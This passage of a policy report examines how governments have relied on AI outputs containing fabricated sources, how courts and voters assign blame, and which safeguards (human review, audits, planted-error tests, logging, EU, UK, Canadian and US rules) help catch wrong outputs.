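Cooper would very probably have reached the same result without the suspect citations. Another judge on the same court had set aside an earlier version of much of the policy in October 2025 because it was vague and HHS had not explained it. HealthDay's *Grants Spared for Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources* (2026) therefore overstates the citations' role.

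The false references could still do lasting damage to the department's case. American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not every programme had to address abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper disregarded this because HHS had written the opposite. The same rule would make it hard for HHS to replace the missing studies with real ones in court. An agency that relied on false references may have to withdraw its decision and make it again, rather than simply correct them.

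The providers won only part of what they wanted. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until a final ruling. He did not restore the terminated grants, because it was unclear whether he or a separate court for claims against the government had the power to do so. The phrase "grants spared" is also misleading. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, one of the plaintiffs, had already begun to lay off staff, and the order gave it a fairer chance of winning new money.

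Cooper gave both sides until 1 September to propose a timetable for the rest of the case. On 3 September, in a separate lawsuit over family planning, government lawyers tried to limit the ruling's influence. Their *Defendants Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026) includes the heading "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks".

### When a false fact is enough

English courts ask more directly whether a false fact affected the decision. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, the Court of Appeal set four conditions for overturning a decision because of a factual mistake. The mistake must concern an existing fact, and the truth must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The claimant must not have caused the mistake, and it must have played a material, though not necessarily decisive, part in the reasoning.

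The invented West Ham match shows that an obvious fabrication can be a weak ground for a legal challenge. If someone used it to challenge the advice against admitting Maccabi fans, they would easily meet the first three conditions, since anyone can look up a fixture list. They would struggle with the fourth, because the police had not mentioned the match to the advisory group before it gave that advice. The exaggerated claims about violence in Amsterdam mattered much more to the risk assessment. But English and Dutch police disagreed about what had happened and what they had told each other, so some of those claims might fail the second condition.

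A claimant in that position could argue instead that the officials breached their duty to inquire, and point to what the police could have checked, such as the Dutch reports they already had. But courts usually give officials considerable freedom to decide how much to investigate, so this argument is not an easy alternative.

### What public bodies tell the court

A public body that goes to court must state the law accurately and explain honestly how it reached its decision, and AI can make it fail at either. In a Crown Prosecution Service case of November 2026, an English prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. The High Court had already warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025) that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that those who cite invented cases may face professional discipline or contempt proceedings.

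An invented precedent is among the easiest fabrications to catch, because the judge and the opposing lawyer can both search for it. It is more troubling from a prosecutor than from most other lawyers, because a defendant's liberty may be at stake and a defendant without a lawyer may not know how to check. A lawyer's duty to check citations is much the same whatever the source of the error. McMahon compared the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT with the conduct of lawyers caught citing invented cases, most of whom had accepted their punishment without trying that excuse.

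In the humanities case, the government also left AI out of its account. It first gave the court 27 documents that it said were the complete record of its decision. None mentioned ChatGPT or keyword searches, and none showed DOGE's part in choosing the grants. McMahon ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. She concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for the rest in good faith.

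The officials had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, so some messages may be permanently lost. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for failing to preserve them. She criticised the practice but refused the request, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. Claimants with less surviving evidence could lose if officials failed to preserve messages in the same way.

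### What judgments cannot show

A court may stop a decision without ever learning that AI contributed to it. In 2025, McMahon suspended the cancellations of humanities grants on free speech grounds before the government had disclosed its use of ChatGPT. She thought then that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but the later documents changed her mind. If the government had given up after the first ruling, the public record would have contained nothing about how Fox chose the grants.

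Governments sometimes try to end a case early, as Australian officials did when one woman challenged her debt under Robodebt. A settlement can compensate people quickly, but it usually leaves the court with no reason to examine the system.

The plaintiffs in these cases were also unusually well placed to sue. Those in the humanities case included the Modern Language Association, with more than 20,000 members, and the American Historical Association, with more than 10,400. Two county governments and a branch of Planned Parenthood led the challenge to HHS. These plaintiffs knew when they had lost their money, had a letter giving a reason, and could find lawyers willing to spend months on the case. Someone who loses a few weeks of benefits because a system wrongly flagged them may have none of these advantages.

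A defeat in court also does not show how often a system is wrong. DOGE would have lost even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly. An agency whose reviewers let thousands of wrong outputs through might never face a judge, because each person affected sees only one decision, and a dispute about one person's benefit rarely produces the records that would reveal a pattern of errors.

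## Who is blamed and what it costs politically

A court can hold a government responsible for an AI output, as the judge in the humanities grants case did, but voters may blame someone else. Political scientists have long argued that leaders delegate unpopular decisions partly so that others take the blame. If this works with AI, a minister can blame the software or its supplier and lose little support. But the public may instead expect officials to use their own judgment, and blame them more if they left the decision to a machine.

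Officials act on what they believe about who will be blamed, whether or not they are right. An official who expects that following a score will protect them has a reason to accept outputs that look doubtful.

### The person nearest the machine

Blame may also fall on someone with much less power than a minister. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that it often falls on the human operator closest to a failure, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

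One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and skimped on valve tests to save money. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

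A benefits office can put its caseworkers in the same position by making them approve every AI output. A caseworker with two minutes per file cannot check much, but their name is on the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

### Experiments on blame

American researchers tested the rival predictions with a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Some of the 2,765 respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had given advice, which the judge either followed or rejected. Everyone rated how much they blamed the judge from 1 to 10.

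Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who followed it about 0.8 points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected its advice to jail the driver about 0.5 points more than one who decided alone. Both increases are small, and advice from a human had much the same effect. Respondents blamed the algorithm too, but that did not reduce the judge's share. The judge's conduct made no difference to whether respondents would vote for the judge. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The results therefore show that an algorithm gives a judge little or no protection from blame, but they are weak evidence that it adds blame.

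If Albright is right that Kentucky's judges followed recommendations to release defendants partly because they could share the blame, they may have misjudged how voters would react. They may also have worried less about the average voter than about an election opponent publicising a single terrible case.

Dutch citizens were no more forgiving than the Americans. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people for *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. Respondents held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff, but they held the organisation more responsible when it had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

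Pointing to a supplier may therefore deflect more blame than pointing to a machine. Research on ordinary outsourcing supports this. James, Jilke and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 people different information about who managed poorly maintained streets in England, to test whether it changed how much they blamed local politicians. *A cross-cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”* extended the test to Hong Kong and South Korea, with 3,600 participants, and supports the idea that contracting out reduces that blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the human user of an AI system less harshly when the story also included a developer, but their view of the AI hardly changed.

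A Chinese experiment supports the first prediction, that AI shields the authorities from blame. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) found that 1,098 citizens blamed government less for administrative errors when AI was involved, whether it made the decision or only assisted a human. The difference from the Dutch and American results could be cultural, but the scenarios also differed. The Chinese one was about administrative errors, while the other two were about discrimination and a death.

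*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes a German laboratory experiment with real money. In it, 149 people solved puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's pay. The substitute was either a person or an algorithm programmed to be as accurate as the people in the room. The affected participant could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

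| Average reward after a bad outcome | Own work | Substitute's work |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Substitute was an algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

Only the gap in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to machines may help people evade punishment. That conclusion depends on the second gap being larger than the first. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the difference between the two gaps, so it could easily be due to chance.

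### When the machine cannot pay

A court cannot order an AI system to pay damages, so jurors who blame the system have to move that blame to somebody else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about private harm from generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors moved some of the AI's share to the victim or to the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed it, depending on how the researchers counted.

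Shifting even a small share of the fault to the victim can cost them a lot of money. If someone loses $100,000 and the jury assigns them 5% of the fault, they still receive $95,000 under comparative negligence, but they receive nothing under contributory negligence, where any fault bars payment.

Claims against public bodies often follow different rules, but the same shift could plausibly happen there. The user would be a caseworker, and the victim might be a claimant who did not answer a letter. Robodebt took a similar approach to people who did not reply.

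### What damages trust

A government can also lose public trust even when no one blames a particular official. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson had 1,460 American adults read about an algorithm that assessed either defendants awaiting trial or risks to children. Some also read about one problem with it. The table shows how much each problem lowered their ratings, on a scale from −10 to 10.

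| Problem | Support for using the algorithm | Trust in its decisions | Expected quality of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Officials cannot explain its recommendations | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Less human contact | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

Bias did the most damage, about a third of a standard deviation. Conservatives initially liked the algorithms more than liberals did, but both groups reacted similarly to the problems. Reduced human contact did the least damage, and its effects on trust and expected quality were not statistically significant at the 5% level. Human contact differs from human review, but this result gives agencies little reason to expect that merely mentioning a reviewer will reassure people.

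Explanations seem to help more. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. The effects differed between the scenarios. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) confirmed in China that explanations increase trust, but found that openness mattered too.

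The content of the explanation may hardly matter to public trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that any form of explanation raised trust, possibly because people appreciate the effort. An agency could therefore gain trust with an explanation that would not help anyone find an error. If an error were later found, the agency would have to defend both the decision and the reason it gave.

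### What known cases cost

In real cases, the political cost has ranged from a withdrawn draft to the fall of a government.

| Case | Political consequence | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | The minister withdrew it | Less than a month after publication |
| Tromsø's school closures | The municipality put the plan on hold | Before councillors had voted |
| West Midlands Police | The chief constable retired, and the watchdog is investigating him and four others | Two months from the first press questions to his retirement, and nine to the announcement about all five |
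| Dutch childcare benefits | The cabinet resigned | More than two years after journalists took up the story |
| Robodebt | The anti-corruption commission found that two former officials had acted corruptly | Almost nine years after the Ombudsman's first report |

Consequences came fastest in the cases involving invented sources and an invented football match, which any journalist could check. It took lawyers to show that income averaging was unlawful, and each victim saw only their own debt. The Birmingham ban was also a national controversy before anyone knew about the AI search, so reporters and MPs were already looking for mistakes.

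Elish's argument fits these cases only partly. The staff member linked to the AI searches in Birmingham is under investigation, but the chief constable lost his job first. Robodebt's planners had removed the caseworkers who might have taken the blame. The anti-corruption commission cleared Scott Morrison because his departments had served him badly, so responsibility moved from a minister to his officials. Blame is probably most likely to reach senior people in cases that go to a national inquiry. When a single benefit decision goes wrong, an agency can discipline the caseworker without anyone outside hearing about it.

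Suppliers have paid little. The software contractors that were sued over MiDAS settled for less than 1% of what Michigan agreed to pay, and Deloitte repaid only part of its fee for the Australian report.

### When denial costs more than the error

In a few cases, officials seem to have suffered more for denying or hiding an error than for making it, but this pattern is not a measured effect.

Craig Guildford twice told MPs that an invented football match in a police report had not come from AI. Two days after he corrected himself, the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. He might have kept her confidence without the denials, but they may not have been decisive, because the inspectorate reported on the same day that the force had also exaggerated the violence in Amsterdam.

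Two officials were found to have acted corruptly over Robodebt because they misled colleagues and the Ombudsman, but nobody was found corrupt simply for using an unlawful method of calculation. After the royal commission uncovered evidence of concealment, claimants' lawyers challenged their earlier settlement and won another A$475 million.

South Africa's minister and Tromsø's chief executive acknowledged the likely role of AI soon after journalists found the false sources, and both governments lost mainly time and credibility. These cases are weak evidence that honesty limits political damage, because neither plan had yet harmed anyone. *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) provides better evidence from survey experiments, in which elected leaders kept more public support after a crisis by accepting responsibility than by shifting it to others. The crises did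 not specifically involve AI.

One likely reason is that an official can blame a chatbot for an invented match, but not for a false statement to Parliament. A denial also gives MPs and journalists a new question to pursue. However, errors that officials successfully hide never become scandals, so concealment may work more often than these cases suggest.

### How legal and political costs feed each other

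Lawsuits can uncover documents that start political arguments. The public might never have learned that a chatbot had labeled a history of plastics as DEI if the judge in the humanities case had not ordered the government to search for the records it had left out.

Political scrutiny can also produce evidence for lawyers. MPs' questions led to Guildford's letter about Copilot, and the royal commission's discoveries reopened the Robodebt settlement. Journalists can sometimes get such evidence without MPs or a commission. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained Rotterdam's welfare risk model through records requests and months of negotiation, and used it to show that the system cast suspicion on vulnerable groups.

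Withdrawing a decision can invite further claims, so officials have a reason not to admit that a method is wrong. Refunds under Australia's Robodebt scheme eventually averaged nearly A$2,000 a person. While the scheme was running, correcting one person's debt after a tribunal ruling cost the government roughly that much, but accepting that the ruling applied to everyone would have cost hundreds of millions. Losing cases one at a time was cheaper for an official protecting that year's budget, even though the delay added victims and left a later government with a larger bill.

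### Costs of one kind without the other

A government can lose in court and suffer little politically. Thérèse Coffey, the minister in charge of Universal Credit when the British government lost the 2020 case about paydays, kept that job for another two years. The ruling concerned a technical rule and a limited group of claimants, and it came during the pandemic. Poland's government also suffered little political damage from losing the case over profiling the unemployed. Its predecessors had introduced the system, so it could abolish the system without admitting a mistake of its own.

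A scandal can also give lawyers little to challenge. South Africa's draft policy embarrassed the government, but nobody had lost a right or a payment under it. Even a resignation may do less political damage than expected. Mark Rutte led the Dutch cabinet that resigned over childcare benefits, then won the election two months later and formed the next government.

### What surveys and scandals leave out

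Respondents in a blame experiment learn exactly what went wrong and who relied on which advice, whereas real voters hear disputed accounts from politicians and newspapers they already trust or distrust. The American story about a judge also covered only a wrongful release, so it could not show whether following a harsh score protects a judge from blame for jailing someone unnecessarily.

Answers also depend on what people have just been thinking about. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study in which people who had first considered the weaknesses of human decisions found AI less problematic. An audience may therefore be more forgiving if a minister opens a debate by talking about biased officials rather than the faulty algorithm.

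The known cases are real, but they came to light because somebody leaked a report, checked a reference or could afford to sue. Researchers cannot use them alone to estimate how likely anyone is to lose their job over a wrong output. They would also need the errors that drew no attention, such as the Robodebt debts that tribunals set aside in unpublished decisions.

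## Which safeguards work

The most common safeguard against wrong AI outputs is requiring a person to review them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and manuals on government use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that these policies protect people.

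### The case against relying on a reviewer

Green's argument has five steps:

1. Governments require human review to catch errors, correct bias and allow for individual circumstances.
2. People cannot reliably do any of these things.
3. The requirement therefore leaves most of the harm in place, while making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt.
4. When harm follows, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.
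5. Agencies should therefore have to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that their staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body should then approve the plan.

Most of the argument against human oversight depends on the claim that people cannot oversee AI systems well. Officials who follow a system let its errors through. Green cites a study in which London police officers judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When officials override a system, they often make the decision worse, as did most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues. Oversight is also awkward because an agency buys a system that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge the predictions.

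Some rules on human review contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis*, the court accepted a reoffending score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use one if it must not affect the outcome.

Green's best example of how blame is assigned comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software also blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the people who reviewed its matches had not chosen to buy it.

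### Where review has worked

Many of the experiments behind Green's second step used participants with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas five of the nine used crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Expertise does not always prevent automation bias, though. The Los Angeles caseworkers knew food benefits well, and wrong chatbot suggestions still misled them on easy questions.

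Reviewers have also done well in real offices. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers compensated for many scores that were too low, as Green acknowledges, and the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial made good use of a similar score. Both groups had evidence that did not come from the tool. So did a British social worker described by an interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026). She used Copilot to summarise an assessment, read the summary and found that it described "something completely different". If she had not checked, the interviewee said, the client might not have received the right care plan.

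There is less evidence that review rules lead governments to adopt bad systems. Green quotes agencies that defended a tool by pointing to human discretion, such as Austria's employment service, which called its algorithm a "second opinion". These quotes show how agencies justify a tool they have chosen, but the agencies might have chosen it without that justification. Australia launched Robodebt and Michigan launched MiDAS with hardly any human review to point to.

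Newer work tries to specify when review can succeed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as something organisations must design and then evaluate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for oversight. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases known to be wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system should also not harm the careers of staff whose managers count closed files.

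Green would accept review that had passed a test, so the dispute is mainly about what to assume when review hasn't been tested. An agency has no basis for assuming its reviewers are good at catching errors, because that ability varies so much between tasks. The safer rule is to require the agency to prove that they are.

### Remedies at the official's desk

Officials can record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output. Green considers this promising and cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which 199 online volunteers used an AI's help to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Volunteers relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when it appeared immediately with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped them most.

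Wrong advice can still mislead people who decide first. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues and the cadets who identified aircraft also decided first, but they changed some of their answers because of wrong advice.

The larger objection is that careful review takes time. At the Los Angeles court, it took 14 minutes per debt file instead of the usual four. An official who has to reach a proper judgment before seeing the AI's output could lose all the time the AI was supposed to save. An agency could instead hide the output at first in only a random tenth of files. It would also learn how often officials agree with the system without seeing its output, as researchers did in Dane County.

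**Showing uncertainty.** A warning on every answer makes people reject good advice along with bad, so to be useful, warnings have to appear mainly on doubtful answers. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The phrases take almost no time to read.

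Agarwal and colleagues found that people make less effort when an AI's output is marked as highly confident, which makes wrong answers with high confidence dangerous. An agency should therefore check the confidence labels against its own cases. Of 100 outputs marked "90% certain", about 90 should be right.

**Explanations.** Officials and lawmakers often ask for explanations, but the evidence that they help people catch errors is poor. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanation was unrelated to how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, people who could see inside a model were worse at noticing its mistakes. There was also no sign that explanations help people catch errors in the experiments with working and retired police officers.

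Pointing officials to the evidence for a recommendation is different from explaining the model. In a trial by Worledge and colleagues, an AI assistant that linked each recommendation to passages in the court file made law students faster and more accurate. The trial tested the whole assistant, so the links may not have caused the improvement, but they at least give a reviewer specific passages to check.

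Green, citing earlier reviews, reports that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify outputs. Training staff on cases with known errors may work better than general warnings because they practise finding mistakes. In Brazil's Federal District, civil servants took a course on AI's limits, and a trained official and the head of the unit then reviewed every AI-assisted document. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) links this method to productivity gains, but those gains do not show that staff catch more errors.

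A manager can plant files with known mistakes in officials' queues and count how many they catch. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If officials catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 19% and 44%. If they catch 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. Reviewing 50 files at four minutes each takes a little over three hours of staff time.

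Agencies can plant errors in case files to count how many of them reviewers catch, and this may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that people often miss rare targets when searching, but that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and prompt feedback made them readier to report rare ones afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this on benefits officers. The count misleads if planted errors are easier to see than real ones, and the agency must remove every planted file before it affects a claimant.

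Requiring officials to open every cited source would have exposed the invented studies in Tromsø's school plan and South Africa's draft AI policy. Confirming that a work exists takes about a minute, so a paper with 20 references needs about 20 minutes. Checking that each work supports the claim might take another ten minutes per reference, or over three hours in total. That is reasonable for a plan to close schools, but too long for a routine email. No trial appears to have measured how many fabrications officials catch this way.

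| Remedy | Tested on | Likely extra time for the official |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Online volunteers | Up to 10 minutes a file |
| Showing uncertainty | Members of the public | Seconds a file |
| Explanations | Volunteers, working and retired police officers | Up to a minute or so a file |
| Training | Mostly users of older automation | Hours per person |
| Planted errors | Volunteers searching images, experts rating videos | 20 minutes for every five planted files |
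| Opening cited sources | Not tested separately | 1 to 11 minutes a source |

An agency can also make it no harder for staff to disagree with an AI recommendation than to agree with it. Beck and colleagues recommend designing tasks so that the workload does not depend on what the AI suggested. The Home Office could, for example, ask immigration staff for a reason when they accept a recommendation as well as when they reject one. If each reason took half a minute, this would add over 800 hours for every 100,000 files, so the department might ask in only a random sample. Beck and colleagues also suggest watching for people who accept or reject everything, but doubt that monitoring alone would change how people review.

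### Choosing which files to review

Review also fails when wrong outputs never reach the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point after a small experiment on sorting policy documents, but the experiment did not test the reviewers.

Reviewers can catch more errors when they receive fewer files. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who spends a little under two minutes on every file catches 30% of errors. If the same reviewer spends the same total time on only the most doubtful fifth of files, each gets nearly nine minutes, and the reviewer catches 83% of the errors in them. If that fifth contains 60% of all errors, the reviewer catches about half of all errors. Reviewers would also have far fewer chances to change a correct output to a wrong one.

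The gain from reviewing only the files a system flags as doubtful depends on how well it identifies them. If the flagged fifth contains less than 36% of the errors, a brief review of every file catches more. No one reviews the other four-fifths, so those decisions become fully automated, which data protection law may forbid or allow only with safeguards. An agency may therefore have to choose between review that satisfies the law and review that catches more errors.

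### Measures in the institution

Managers can fix problems that reviewers have no power to fix. The table matches each measure to a case where it might have helped.

| Measure | Case | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch, with a pass mark | HMRC's travel-data checks | The pilot confirmed ineligibility in only 54% of investigated matches, which could have delayed the rollout |
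| Sample audits | MiDAS | A few dozen files would have revealed the false findings of fraud |
| Independent validation | Robodebt | An outside expert could have seen that averaging misstates fortnightly income |
| Logs of AI use | West Midlands Police | The chief constable could have traced the invented match before he testified |
| Notice to affected people | MiDAS | Letters could have reached claimants who no longer opened their online accounts |
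| Appeals that apply to similar cases | Robodebt | A tribunal ruling against averaging could have stopped it for everyone |
| Power to suspend | Dutch childcare benefits | An outside body could have halted recoveries after an in-house lawyer's warning in 2017 |

A test before launch protects people only if a bad result can stop the launch. Robodebt's pilots showed that most people would not contact the agency, and the planners went ahead anyway. Green wants agencies to test how well people make decisions with the algorithm, first with volunteers and then with practitioners, and to keep monitoring after launch. Testing the algorithm alone can show that it is accurate, but not whether officials will misuse it.

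In a sample audit, an auditor picks cases at random, works out the right answer without seeing the system's output, and compares the two. If the auditor checks 400 files and finds 16 wrong outputs, the system's true error rate is probably between 2.5% and 6.4%. At 14 minutes a file, the audit takes about 93 hours, less than 5% of the 2,000 hours that the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend on debt files each year.

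The same audit gives a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, because it contains only 16 errors. If they caught five, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. Planting more errors for reviewers to find makes the estimate more precise, so an agency needs both methods to learn how many wrong outputs get past review.

A small audit is enough to detect a very high error rate. Michigan eventually reversed about 70% of the fraud findings in its full review. If an auditor had checked a random 20 of the reviewed findings, there would have been a 98% chance of finding at least ten wrong ones.

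Independent validation means a check by someone with no stake in the system, who doesn't need it to save money or its contract to be renewed. Such checks are easily postponed. DWP delayed its check of the medical matching tool because staff seemed content with it, but this didn't show that the tool was accurate, since staff who rarely notice errors would also be content.

Logs take almost no staff time and are most useful after something has gone wrong. In the humanities grants case, the surviving record of ChatGPT's answers became the main evidence of discrimination. A log should record the question as well as the answer, because a badly framed question can explain a bad answer.

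Notice and appeals let the person who knows the facts correct the agency's errors. A claimant knows which fortnights she worked, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess. But people who appeal are not a random sample, so an agency cannot calculate its error rate from the appeals it loses. Appeals also don't reveal fraud that the system missed, because nobody appeals against it. The main lesson of Robodebt's tribunals is that a successful appeal has to affect other cases too. An agency could require its lawyers to search for similar cases whenever a tribunal rejects a method.

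The power to suspend a system does little good if the officials who hold it want the system to continue. Australian officials could have stopped income averaging at any time, but the budget depended on it. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. A trigger works best if the agency sets it in advance. For example, an agency could commit to suspending any fraud tool if a monthly audit finds that more than 5% of its flags were wrongly upheld. Officials who kept the tool running past that limit would then have to explain why.

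### The European Union's AI Act

As of December 2026, the Act's main rules on human review do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The list includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and various uses in policing, migration and the courts. If a public authority's system is in use by that date and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

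The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the companies that supply systems to ensure that reviewers can understand a system's limits, override it and stop it. Reviewers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy because the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify.

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, a stronger rule requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 30% of false matches, together they would stop 51%, since either can block the match. However, national or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

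Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a public body that uses a high-risk AI system must assign reviewers with competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. The body must also tell people when it uses the system to help make decisions about them, and keep logs for at least six months. That minimum is short, given that MiDAS examined claims up to six years old and Robodebt reached back five years.

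Before first using such a system, most public bodies will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists what the assessment must cover, including who could be harmed, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. An agency has to describe its oversight but does not have to show that its reviewers catch errors, an omission Green criticised in earlier policies.

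The AI Act's delayed duties have not begun, so nobody can measure compliance with them yet. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had so far published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, still argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only bought the EU time.

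An official who asks a general chatbot about a football club will probably fall outside all three articles, because the search is not a listed use. By contrast, an agency that turned a chatbot into a tool for judging benefit claims could take on a supplier's duties. For everyday use, the main duty is to promote AI literacy. The Omnibus weakened this duty too, replacing the requirement to ensure that staff know enough with one to take measures that support their learning.

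The Act also requires labels on published AI-written text about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and an organisation takes responsibility for it. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* describes a voluntary code with more detailed commitments. Neither the rule nor the code would require a label on a confidential police report.

### Britain and Canada

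Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A significant decision now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must then give the affected person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. But the Act also lets organisations make many more decisions without a human, with tighter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

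Whether the Act's safeguards apply depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" human involvement. The Act requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and lets ministers add detail by regulation. It does not set a minimum review time per file or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An agency could therefore avoid the safeguards by claiming that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved, even if they catch almost nothing. A good way to test such a claim would be to plant errors and count how many the caseworkers catch.

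The Act would not have prevented the Birmingham ban. Officers and a committee made the decision, it concerned a group of fans, and nobody treated the searches that produced the false claims as automated decision-making.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is broader in one respect, because it covers systems that assist federal officials as well as those that replace them. Departments rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, publish the result, and take on more duties at higher levels. These duties include outside review, notice, explanations and a way to challenge the decision. Green quotes the 2021 text, which states that for the top two levels "the final decision must be made by a human". The government has since revised the Directive.

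Canada comes closest to Green's proposal by requiring departments to assess a system before they use it. But Green found no policy, in Canada or elsewhere, that required a test of how well officials and an algorithm work together. The Directive also does not bind provinces or cities, and federal employees who use a chatbot for background research are mostly subject to guidance instead. Published impact assessments show what departments promised, but no study seems to have examined whether the Directive has reduced wrong decisions.

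### The American memorandum

In April 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It directs American federal agencies to adopt AI quickly and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. These practices include testing before launch, impact assessments, human oversight, monitoring and appeals. According to the National Law Review, a use is high-impact when the output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or similar interests. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risks of such a use, it must stop.

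This is the only one of the four regimes with much evidence on compliance. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or end the use. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and it lists the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs among those that had finished. Others still had work to do, a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely, and some had reclassified their uses.

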